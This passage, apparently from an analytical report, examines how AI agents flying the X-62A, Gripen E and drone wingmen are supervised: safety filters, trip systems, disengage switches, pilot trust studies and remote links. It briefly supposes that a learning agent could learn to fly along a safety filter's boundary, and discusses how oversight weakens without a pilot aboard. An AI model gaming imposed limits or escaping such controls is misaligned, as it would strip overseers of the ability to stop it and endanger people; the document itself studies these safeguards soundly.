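Minimum separation is harder to protect in this way. Kohler writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This was most likely their combined closing speed, with each jet flying at about 600 miles per hour, although Defense News treats it as the speed of the jets and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports Mach 2. At that closing speed, two aircraft on a collision course 2,000 feet apart would meet in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who waited until the danger was obvious would act too late. Protection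 had to come earlier, from the agent's training, automatic limits, the gradual build-up of the tests and the human pilot in the other F-16, who could also turn away.

An agent can still break a limit that exists only in its training, such as Shield AI's rule about closing speed. Engineers can therefore also put a filter between the agent and the flight controls. The filter passes on safe commands and alters unsafe ones.

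*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of such a filter, called Guardrails, on the X-62A. It uses control barrier functions, a mathematical method for keeping a moving system inside a boundary. Let $h$ be the margin left before the aircraft reaches a limit, such as its height above the altitude floor. In its simplest form, the method requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h,$$

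where $\gamma$ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. Among all the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the pilot or agent asked for:

$$u = \arg\min_{v}\ \lVert v-u_{\text{asked}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge -\gamma h.$$

With a floor of 10,000 feet and $\gamma$ set at 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 200 feet per second at 12,000 feet, 50 at 10,500 feet and zero at the floor. The pilots' rule about closing speed has much the same form, with distance to the other aircraft in place of height. A real filter is more complicated, because the X-62A takes commands for how fast to pitch and roll and cannot change its rate of descent instantly. The filter has to act before the aircraft can no longer avoid breaking the limit.

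In flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, Guardrails passed all 14 of its test points, some of which combined several limits. In some, pilots deliberately tried to exceed the limits. A human pilot was in the loop throughout, so the software was restraining a person rather than an AI agent. The software filters commands regardless of who issued them, so the result should carry over to an agent to some extent. But a pilot pushes against a limit for a few minutes, while a learning agent that trains with the filter may find that flying right along the boundary is advantageous and do it all the time.

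As a backup to the training and the filters, the X-62A has a safety trip system, which automatically disconnects the experimental software when the aircraft crosses a preset limit. The pilot then flies on with the ordinary controls. The pilots can also disengage the agent themselves, using a switch that works independently of it. Kohler explains that machine learning was historically off limits in such flying because of the high risk and the lack of independent control.

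That independence also explains how the team could change so much software so quickly. The AFRL official credited the safety trip system with letting the team refly agents within hours without running into airworthiness problems. If the layer that cuts the agent off works and stays the same, engineers can test each new version of the agent in flight without first proving it safe. This arrangement is very good for testing, but it depends on having someone or something that can safely take over from the agent, which in the X-62A was a trained pilot.

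### What an unused switch proves

Kohler reports that the test pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Hefron said they had not taken control from the agents in the run-up either, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The team achieved this within a year of installing the first agents, with the agents flying close to another jet at high speed.

The 21 flights without a takeover are weaker evidence about how often an agent would need someone to intervene. If the chance of needing a takeover on any flight is $p$, the chance of 21 flights without one is $(1-p)^{21}$. With $p$ at 13 per cent, that is still about one in twenty, so the flights cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that roughly one flight in eight would need a takeover. Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the flights as repeated trials of one system, when the pilots were switching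 between agents from several developers and the engineers were rewriting the software as they went.

A count of switch use also leaves out milder problems. For example, the pilots thought the agent was closing too fast and dealt with it in the debrief instead of in the air. Officials have not said how often an automatic safety trip cut an agent off, or how often someone called "knock it off". DARPA says in a video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. Shield AI describes its own aim slightly differently, as "near-zero" safety violations.

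Officials refused to give the win–loss record, citing national security. Hefron argued that asking who won misses much of what the team was testing, which is reasonable for a safety test. But the record also matters for judging safety, because an agent that keeps its distance from its opponent will rarely frighten its safety pilots. Without the results, an outsider cannot tell whether the agents flew safely only because they were not fighting hard.

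The results would also help settle whether the winning agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials owed its success to risks no air force would accept. In the Trials' gun model, an attacker who broke off at 1,000 feet would have given up only the closest and most damaging 500 feet of the gun's range. One who stayed 2,000 feet away would have done at most 0.4 points of damage per second, instead of 1. The separation rule may have weakened the agents a lot or only a little, depending on how they flew.

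Valpiani said there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The 2023 flights showed that a test team with special equipment and expert pilots can operate such an aircraft safely, but a squadron would need to do so without that team.

### The X-62A after the dogfights

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew aboard the X-62A in May 2024. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports that the jet pursued a crewed aircraft at more than 550 miles per hour. A safety pilot sat in the back seat, as on every flight of the aircraft under agent control, and FlightGlobal quotes the Air Force as saying that the flight controls "remained untouched". The flight was as much a political gesture as a test, though Kendall had presumably read the safety case with some care before flying.

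For years the agents worked from an artificial picture of the fight. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors and had not faced a contested environment or an uncooperative opponent.

The flights of April 2026 began to change that. In a programme called HAVE HEAT, agents steered the X-62A towards a target using live data from an infrared pod that detects the heat of other aircraft. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, counts 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. The target was a T-38 jet trainer, according to Ryan (2026) in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. The pilots aboard now had to watch for a new kind of mistake, since an agent might fly well but towards the wrong point because of inaccurate sensor data. Over Edwards, with a single expected target,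 a pilot could check by looking out of the window. The tests did not require the agent to work out which of several aircraft to intercept.

A second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, ran in parallel. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the team installed a third-party agent and tested enhanced safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits its users have set. If the rules work with any supplier's agent, a test school or air force can set the limits itself instead of relying on each supplier to train them in. The Aviationist (2026) had reported in February on tests of missile-evasion software, also with pilots aboard who could disengage it. A pilot escaping a real missile would descend below the minimum altitude set for training, so someone has to decide in advance which limits still apply during evasion.

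The next upgrades will give the X-62A a radar and modern data links. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was also flying a standard F-16 from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, one of a group the Air Force has converted under a programme called VENOM. The conversion leaves the jet's core software alone, and the pilot changes between human and agent control with a switch. DARPA describes this as having a human on the loop. That term fits the flying, because the pilot watches it and can stop it, but it does not specify who would release a weapon. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and a DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform, and how far anyone could trust it, in the confusion of war.

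### Centaur in the Gripen E

The Swedish Defence Materiel Administration, the state's military procurement agency, funded Saab's Project Beyond. The German company Helsing, in which Saab holds a 5 per cent stake, supplied Centaur, an agent trained by reinforcement learning. According to *AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025), a presentation by Saab's head of advanced programmes, the main aim was to develop an agent and fly it in an ordinary production aircraft in under six months, with no special computers. The secondary aim was to beat a human pilot beyond visual range.

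The project started on 1 January 2025. Helsing produced about one new version of Centaur a week, each trained for three to four days on the equivalent of some 30 years of flying. Saab tried each version in its Gripen simulators and told Helsing what it found. The last phase before the first flight, which covered testing and getting a permit to fly, seems to have run only from 9 to 28 May.

According to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025), which reproduces the company's announcement, Centaur made three flights, the first on 28 May and the third on 3 June. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports instead that the first two were "via a simulator". Perhaps only the opponent was simulated on those two flights, which would fit other reports that Centaur met a crewed adversary on the third.

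That adversary was a Gripen D, an older two-seat model. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that both fighters had support from an airborne early-warning aircraft, which supplied extra target data and command information. The testers varied the starting distance, the speeds and the angles at which the fighters met, and in some runs they cut off the command data to see how Centaur coped. Nilsson adds that the fighters had to stay within a predefined combat area and that each side aimed to win if it could.

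The Gripen E has one seat, so its pilot had several jobs. The pilot handed control to Centaur, which then carried out the manoeuvres and cued the pilot when to fire. The pilot was also the safety pilot and, Nordic Defence Sector reports, was ready to take over if necessary. The missiles were simulated, but on most accounts firing real ones would have been the pilot's job.

Reports vary in their wording on this point. Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* and TWZ both describe cues to the pilot, while Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says Centaur issues "fire commands". Nilsson's diagram of the agent lists target engagement among its possible actions, along with navigation and manoeuvring. So the restriction in the 2025 flights looks like a choice about how to connect the agent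 to the aircraft, and Saab or its customer could choose differently. Even with the restriction, a cue may work much like a command if the pilot gets into the habit of firing on it.

The same diagram shows the rules of engagement among Centaur's inputs, along with the mission plan, sensor data and tasks from commanders. For an agent to use such rules, people have to turn orders written for officers into a form software can apply, and decide what the agent should do when the orders are ambiguous. The 2025 flights hardly tested this because they involved one known opponent in an agreed area.

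Saab was more open than the US Air Force about who won. Nilsson gives the result as "50/50…in May" and wonders how Centaur would do after another 150 years of training. He doesn't give the number of fights, which matters because a record of three wins and three losses, for example, would be compatible with a true winning rate anywhere between 12 and 88 per cent. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a test pilot, concluded that a human victory was no longer a given, which is about as much as an even score can support. Three flights are not enough evidence for his further prediction that the pilots who still have a chance will soon lose it.

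One of Nilsson's closing questions, which concerns judgement more than performance, is whether tactics belong to the air force or to industry. A fighter squadron traditionally develops and teaches its own tactics. When a company trains the agent, its engineers decide many of the agent's tactics, and the pilot who later flies with it may have had no say in them.

### Saab's own agents in 2026

Saab announced in November 2026 that it had also been flying its own agents. Felstead (2026), in *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents*, reports that these flights began in 2025, while AIN, in *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), reports that testing had been under way for around two years. One agent controlled a Gripen E in combat scenarios beyond visual range, as Centaur had. AIN also lists other tasks, such as denying an area to an enemy and assessing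 battle damage. Work on Centaur continues.

Nilsson told journalists that the agents were ready for operational deployment and that only the customer's ability to absorb them was delaying it. He thought absorption might take months or a few years, though this is a manufacturer's view of its own product. *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026), which draws on Saab's press material, reports the flights without any scores or count of pilot interventions. The absorption Nilsson describes also includes most of the human work this kind of system requires, such as training pilots to supervise it and deciding when they may let it fly.

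Saab has meanwhile gained access to far more computing power. Felstead reports that it could previously turn one hour of an agent's flying in a simulator into 1,200 hours, and can now turn it into a billion. This will greatly speed up training, but it will not by itself correct mistakes in the simulator, which the agent will keep encountering. Shield AI's engineers found that simulation and real flight do not match exactly, and they relied on flights and pilots' comments to find the differences, a process that more computing power does not speed up. Nilsson seems well aware of the problem, since he asked how Saab could industrialise learning without compromising evidence, control or flight validation.

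### What the pilot could see and stop

The pilots in the X-62A were guarding mainly against a crash. They could detect most of the warning signs directly, by seeing the other jet through the canopy, reading the altitude on the display and feeling the force of a turn. Their only remedy was to switch the agent off, which was well suited to preventing a crash except in the last second or so of a head-on pass. With two people aboard, one could also monitor the test equipment while the other watched the flying.

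The Gripen pilot faced an easier flying problem but a harder tactical one. With the opponent beyond sight, there was usually more time to take control and little risk of collision, but serious errors were harder to spot. A smooth turn in the wrong direction can lose the fight two minutes later, and a cue to fire that looks right on the display can point to the wrong aircraft. The pilot would judge the cue largely from the same sensors and data links that Centaur had used, so an error in the data could mislead both. Switching the agent off is simple, but recognising the need to do so is difficult and requires an independent source of information, such as a controller on the ground or in the early-warning aircraft.

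Johan Segertoft, who heads Saab's Gripen business, insists that the pilot remains the commander of the aircraft. He adds that an agent gives the pilot "a lot of free brain power" for other things. Both statements can be true, but the more attention the pilot gives to other things, the less is left for checking the agent. A pilot who returns to the display only when a firing cue appears has missed the manoeuvres that led up to it. Watching Centaur was a large part of the pilot's job in the test flights, but in service it would compete with all the pilot's other tasks.

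### When nobody is aboard

Several of these safeguards remain possible in an uncrewed aircraft. Engineers can keep the altitude floor, the separation limit and the filter that enforces them. They can test the agent in simulation first, then fly it cautiously before flying it aggressively. Pilots can review recordings in a debrief, and the pilot of an opposing or accompanying jet can complain that the agent came too close.

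In the X-62A, the pilot could reach the disengage switch and needed no radio to use it. A remote supervisor needs a working link, which an enemy will try to jam. When Saab's testers cut the command data, Centaur lost some information, but the pilot could still stop it. On an uncrewed aircraft, losing the link could remove both the information and the ability to intervene at once, probably when the fight was most confused.

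Even when a stop command gets through, something else then has to fly the aircraft. In both test aircraft, the agent handed control back to a pilot who could fly home. Without a pilot aboard, more software has to take over, perhaps a routine that levels the wings and leaves the area. Engineers can test such a routine thoroughly, and it would respond to many failures faster than a person. It would be less useful in failures nobody had anticipated, which test pilots are there to handle.

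Some limits also lose part of their purpose without a pilot aboard. An uncrewed jet can turn harder than a human body can stand, and its owner may accept a greater risk of losing it near the ground. Relaxing those limits is sensible if only the aircraft is at stake. But keeping a set distance from crewed jets still protects the people in them, and flying low can still endanger people on the ground. The air force therefore has to review its training rules and work out whom each one protects.

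The Gripen arrangement for firing can work without a pilot aboard only if a person elsewhere receives the cue and enough information to judge it while there is still time to refuse. None of the flights with a pilot aboard tested this.

An official quoted in the research laboratory's version of Kohler's report says testing is meant to start in a digital environment, move to the X-62A to explore new behaviour quickly, and finish with uncrewed flights for final validation. Under that plan, the remote link and the automatic fallback might not get a serious trial until there is no pilot aboard. Testers could try them earlier by putting the supervisor on the ground and deliberately interrupting the link, while a safety pilot stays in the cockpit with orders to intervene only if these substitutes for the pilot fail.

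## Auto GCAS and the ACE trust studies: how pilots come to rely on automation

Since 2014, US Air Force pilots have flown F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that takes control when a crash into the ground is imminent, steers the jet away and then gives control back to the pilot. Auto GCAS follows fixed rules and is not an AI agent, but it reverses the roles in the X-62A, where a person stood by to take over if the software endangered the aircraft. Researchers followed its introduction in ordinary squadrons for three years.

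Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. Earlier systems mostly gave warnings, but an unconscious pilot cannot respond to one, as *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out, and a disoriented pilot may make the wrong correction.

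### When the software takes over

Auto GCAS compares the jet's predicted trajectory with a profile of the terrain. When the two touch, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5 G) until it is clear of the terrain, according to Edwards AFB.

Pilots feared that Auto GCAS would pull the aircraft up when they did not need it to. Fighter pilots sometimes dive at the ground on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up would spoil an attack. Slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) trace the system's development back to 1983 or earlier and mention "fierce resistance" from pilots.

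A fixed minimum height would have proved them right, because the room a jet needs depends on how steeply it is diving. If a jet flies at constant speed $V$ with its wings level and pulls $n$ G out of a dive at angle $\gamma$, it loses a height of roughly

$$h = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}.$$

An aircraft flying at 600 miles per hour loses about 800 feet when it pulls out of a 30-degree dive at 5 G, and about 2,800 feet when it pulls out of a 60-degree dive. A system that always pulled up at 2,800 feet would interrupt the pilot in the shallower dive more than four seconds too early.

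The designers therefore measured the margin in time and let pilots set it. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up at their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the engineers tell whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than intended. An automatic recovery doesn't feel like a nuisance if it starts after the pilot would have pulled up. The software has to act between that point and the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. This interval is called the nuisance budget.

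The designers also ranked three principles: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions, in that order. They put avoiding collisions last because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off if it keeps interfering, and then it cannot save them. The designers accepted that it would miss some crashes and aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds that had happened before.

Pilots also get some warning, because two arrowheads, called chevrons, move towards each other on the head-up display as the jet nears the point of recovery.

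The Air Force had good evidence that the system worked before squadrons received it. Air Combat Command reports that testing, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups, with no failures. If the tests resembled real use, the same calculation used for the X-62A's 21 flights rules out a failure rate above about one in 560 pull-ups, at 95 per cent confidence.

### How squadron pilots came to trust it

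Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to their trust in the system. The pilots also valued its reliability, the chevrons, and a recovery that resembled the one they had been trained to fly. Unlike most squadron pilots, however, the test pilots had seen the system work many times.

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) was the team's first report on the squadrons and drew on semi-structured interviews from the first year. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises all three years, from 2015 to 2018, during which the team sampled about 500 F-16 pilots.

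| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Varied, moderate at best | about 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | around 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | about 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto GCAS, early errors made them uncertain, and some units flew with it switched off. Then the system automatically recovered a student's jet from what would have been a fatal dive, and the video spread among the squadrons. Lyons calls this the tipping point. By the third year, the system was part of the pilots' training. A new kind of nuisance activation had worried them in the second year, but a fix was coming.

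The samples shrank by about 40 per cent, so unhappy pilots may have dropped out, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large change. The activation rate in the last column is presumably the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery. If so, about two-thirds of the pilots in the third year trusted the system very highly without having experienced one. They relied on training, other people's stories and a video. Their trust was probably justified, but the best reason for it was the test record, and a dramatic video could have persuaded them to trust a worse system too.

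Pilots can also trust a safety system too much. Lyons and colleagues warned that some might fly more aggressively because they expected the system to save them, or use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could go. By the third year, units had made the chevrons part of training and operations for strafing (attacking ground targets with the gun). This may well have made strafing safer, but it is close to the kind of use described in the warning.

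AFRL's latest official count is 11 pilots and 10 F-16s saved, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. The figure is now old, and such counts depend on what qualifies as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that for the F-22, which has a different version of the system, the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counted one. Other forces evidently find the record convincing. Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy will fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, and NEWSru.co.il (2026) reports that Israel will soon put it in its F-16s.

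### Measuring trust while an agent fights

Auto GCAS acts for a few seconds when the pilot has failed to. DARPA's ACE programme, which produced the X-62A dogfights, required more of pilots. Its plan was for an agent to fly the whole dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle from the same cockpit. Checking the agent would take attention away from the pilot's other work, as in the Gripen.

The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory put sensors in the cockpits of its L-29s, two-seat jet trainers. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the sensors recorded pilots' physiological responses as clues to whether they trusted the agent. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the agent generated commands and a safety pilot carried them out. This made the flights safer, but a pilot who knows that a colleague is at the controls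 has less reason to worry about what the agent will do.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports on nine pilots who flew nine short combat scenarios in real aircraft. Each pilot worked on a mission-management task while monitoring an agent flying the dogfight. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, estimated their mental workload and scored the management task. They proposed three signs of trust that a computer could calculate during the flight: whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot looked across to check on it, and how hard the pilot was working.

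Each of these signs is ambiguous. For example, a pilot who rarely looks at the agent may trust it or may be too busy to look. Highland and colleagues checked their signs against conventional trust questionnaires but left it to later work to establish whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low.

After the L-29 flights, DARPA held a simulator event in January 2023 and planned X-62A flights for later that year to calibrate pilots' trust. DARPA's *ACE*, a short summary of the programme, describes the dogfights but reports no results on trust.

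*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a later experiment, partly funded by ACE, that tested a system to help pilots divide their attention. Pilots again did other combat tasks during real manoeuvres, but this time the agents only appeared to be in control. With the system, the pilots did better at their tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The better scores suggest that they used their attention well. The rise in trust is harder to judge, because it is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before.

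### What pilots say and what they do

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) suggests that asking pilots about trust is a poor way to predict what they will do. Seventeen US Army aviators each did four five-minute trials on a computer. They had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time, and could hand any of these tasks to automation. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in half the trials and 90 per cent reliable in the others.

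Neither the aviators' trust ratings nor the automation's reliability predicted how much they used the automation. They handed over tracking and resource management more than the other tasks. They were more likely to accept an on-screen prompt to turn on the automation when their workload was high. If that also holds in combat, a busy pilot may be more likely to accept a cue to fire, regardless of how much the pilot trusts the agent.

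With 17 people and short trials, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust or reliability. Equal use at both reliability levels also does not prove that the aviators were wrong. They scored higher the more they used the automation, and if the automation did better than they could by hand even at 70 per cent reliability, heavy use made sense in both conditions.

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) studied trust in a setting closer to air combat. Twenty-eight people, half of them military pilots, sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four drone wingmen against enemy air defences. In each mission, a tablet showed a confidence score for each of five contacts, some real and some decoys, based on the drones' combined sensor data. A score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. The experimenters secretly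 controlled whether the scores were right, and after each decision participants learned whether the contact was real.

On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.8 in missions where most or all of the recommendations were good and 2.4 where most or all were bad. Participants also followed bad recommendations less often, so both reported trust and behaviour responded to reliability in this study. Immediate feedback probably helped, but a pilot who fires at a distant contact may not get any. Even with feedback, participants identified fewer contacts correctly when the recommendations were bad.

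In one mission the first three recommendations were good and the last two bad, and in another the first three were bad and the last two good. Trust was clearly higher in the first mission, and Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored it. But they compared averages over whole missions, and the first mission's average would have been higher even if trust had followed accuracy perfectly, because more of its ratings would have come after good recommendations.

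### Whether reliance is calibrated

Neither a trust rating nor a record of use can show whether a pilot relies on an agent to the right degree. That also requires knowing how well the agent performs, and how well the pilot would do without it. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation from the company SoarTech, borrows a simple test from the researchers Okamura and Yamada. Let $P_{\text{agent}}$ be the agent's chance of success at a task, $P_{\text{pilot}}$ the pilot's own chance, and $P_{\text{trust}}$ the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance. Then

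$$\text{over-trust:}\quad P_{\text{trust}} > P_{\text{pilot}} > P_{\text{agent}}$$

$$\text{under-trust:}\quad P_{\text{trust}} < P_{\text{pilot}} < P_{\text{agent}}.$$

A pilot who would succeed at a task 70 per cent of the time may believe that an agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time. If the agent actually succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the pilot trusts it too much and will hand over a task that he or she would do better. If it succeeds 75 per cent of the time, the pilot still overestimates it, but handing over is the right decision. The test therefore detects only the mistakes that lead to a wrong choice.

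In practice, $P_{\text{agent}}$ is the hard term to estimate. SoarTech built a virtual-reality cockpit display that showed whether the agent classified its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, and estimated its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the position indicator useful. Taylor reports that the win estimate was difficult to compute and would be useful only if it were reliable. An article in War on the Rocks recommends that the Air Force give pilots similar guidance in a manual, with probabilities based on how hard a task is for the agent rather than for a person.

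How often a pilot takes over depends on the pilot's caution as well as the agent's errors, which limits its use as a measure. A briefing from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), notes that developers of self-driving cars use a measure of this kind, miles per disengagement, and DARPA considered it for ACE.

Two hypothetical agents each make 1,000 manoeuvring decisions. Agent A makes 100 errors and agent B makes 10. Pilots take over from each agent 100 times and catch 80 per cent of its errors. A needless takeover carries a 1-point penalty, because it distracts the pilot and may waste a good position. An uncorrected error carries a 5-point penalty, and a justified takeover carries none.

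| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 10 |
| Takeovers | 100 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 80 | 8 |
| Needless takeovers | 20 | 92 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 20 | 2 |
| Cost if nobody takes over | 500 | 50 |
| Cost with takeovers | 120 | 102 |

A takeover rate of 10 per cent reduces the penalty of flying with agent A by about three-quarters but doubles it with agent B. A pilot who was sensibly careful with agent A and kept the same habits with agent B would therefore do more harm than good by taking over.

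The result also depends on how many points an uncorrected error loses. If it loses more than 11.5, the takeovers are worthwhile even with agent B, because correcting eight errors then saves more points than the 92 needless takeovers waste. A steering error might lose fewer points than that, while firing a missile at an airliner would lose far more. A pilot should therefore take over from the same agent more readily when it is about to fire than when it is turning.

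### Does trust in Auto GCAS carry over?

Auto GCAS is unusually easy to judge. It responds to terrain rather than to an opponent who might try to deceive it, and everyone agrees that aircraft should not hit the ground. It makes one familiar manoeuvre, and pilots usually know when it has just saved them.

An agent that chooses tactics has almost none of these advantages. Its opponent adapts, and experienced pilots may disagree about whether a turn was a good idea. Winning the fight doesn't prove that it was, because the opponent may have made a worse mistake. The agent's best tactic may also look wrong to a pilot, as the head-on gun pass did in the AlphaDogfight Trials. Developers may also replace the agent often, as Helsing did with Centaur, and experience with an old version is only partial evidence about the next.

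The available studies suggest that people do not readily transfer trust, though none tested this transfer. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that one unreliable drone did not make fighter pilots distrust similar drones in an experiment. Lyons, one of the researchers, cautioned that this was a single study and needed replication. Scielzo and Lin likewise found that trust from one mission had little effect on the next. However, Ranes and colleagues found that aviators who were generally inclined to trust technology also reported more trust in the automation they had used. A good experience with Auto GCAS might therefore still help if it made pilots more inclined to trust technology in general.

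Researchers could directly test whether trust in Auto GCAS carries over to a tactical agent by having F-16 pilots with and without Auto GCAS experience supervise the same agent, which would be set up to make some errors. If the pilots with Auto GCAS experience checked the agent less and missed more errors, their trust would have carried over when it should not have.

The designers' method of earning pilots' trust is easier to transfer to a tactical agent. They asked pilots when an intervention would be unwelcome and designed the system around their answers. Designers of a tactical agent could similarly ask pilots which manoeuvres they want to know about in advance and how much warning they need.

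### Getting used to an agent

Many developers favour gradual exposure, in which pilots first use an agent for tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, learn how it behaves, and give it more authority as its record improves. A pilot who first uses an agent in a war is likely to reject it outright or accept whatever it does. The history of Auto GCAS supports the gradual approach, since pilots who were confused and sceptical in the first year understood the system by the third. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) re-examines data from numerous test flights to trace how staff's trust changed in a Canadian aircraft that could fly with a safety pilot aboard or under remote supervision.

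The objection is that people get used to a system whether or not it is any good, and Auto GCAS training illustrates the problem. Instructors had pilots practise with a related function called PARS, in which the pilot triggers the recovery manoeuvre. Lyons found that using PARS increased trust in Auto GCAS. Pilots who used it learned that the jet could roll upright and pull up safely, but not whether Auto GCAS would choose the right moment to do so, which was what they had doubted. Their trust grew more than this experience justified, though fortunately the test programme had already supplied the missing evidence about timing.

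Familiarity could do more harm with an agent. A pilot might watch it fly well for 50 hours against opponents it handles easily, then trust it against an opponent it has never faced. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

Gradual exposure can still work if it includes failures. Instructors can plant errors in simulator fights and record whether pilots catch them, and show pilots the agent's defeats as well as its victories. They can also decide in advance what record the agent needs before it gets more authority, so that they do not base the decision on growing comfort with it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent makes a certain error less than once in 1,000 decisions, the record would need to include about 3,000 independent decisions without that error. Strictly, testers would have to start again whenever the developers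 changed the agent, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation. Testers would use live flights mainly to check how far they could trust the simulation.

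## Drone wingmen: the pilot as supervisor and the authority to fire

A drone wingman carries no safety pilot. The person responsible for it may be miles away, flying another fighter and fighting the same enemy. The US Air Force has built its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme around this arrangement. In June 2026 it ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), the service wants more than 150 of these aircraft before the end of the decade, and the Pentagon has requested about $1.15 billion for the programme in fiscal 2027.

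### Two layers of software and a person

Each CCA has two layers of software. Flight software handles basic operations and keeps the aircraft safe. Mission software takes a short order from a person and works out the actions needed to carry it out, which makes it an AI agent whether or not it learned its tactics by trial and error. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, calls the mission software "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

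The operator of the YFQ-44A drone has no stick or throttle. On an early flight, the operator launched the aircraft by pressing a button and then supervised while it flew its route and landed on its own, an Anduril spokesperson told the defence publisher Janes. Anduril calls this flying "semi-autonomous", a term that here describes only how the aircraft flies. Whether the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon system depends on who selects the target.

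A government standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, lets the Air Force run one company's mission software on another company's aircraft. The Air Force has paired software from Collins, part of RTX, with the YFQ-42A and software from Shield AI with the YFQ-44A, according to its article *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture*. In February 2026 an operator at a ground console commanded a YFQ-42A through the Collins software for more than four hours, according to UAS Vision's *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone with Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*. On another flight, a YFQ-44A completed a set of test points under Shield AI's program, Hivemind, then switched in mid-air to Anduril's program, Lattice, and flew the same points again. Stassis's *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026) reports that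 by November Hivemind had flown several CCAs in formation and through tactics for combat beyond visual range.

Being able to swap programs keeps the Air Force from depending on a single supplier, but it can make the supervising pilot's job harder. Two programs can pass the same test points and still respond differently to the same order in a fight, with one closing early and the other hanging back. A pilot who has learned to predict the first has little basis for predicting the second, and the aircraft looks the same with either. The cockpit display should at least show which program is running.

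Without a stick and throttle, a CCA's supervisor also can't take over the flying when something goes wrong, as the pilots in the X-62A can. The supervisor can only send another order to the aircraft's own software. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert and that the type resumed flight testing in May after a month on the ground. Whatever the cause, there was no pilot aboard to try to save the aircraft.

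### One F-22 and one drone

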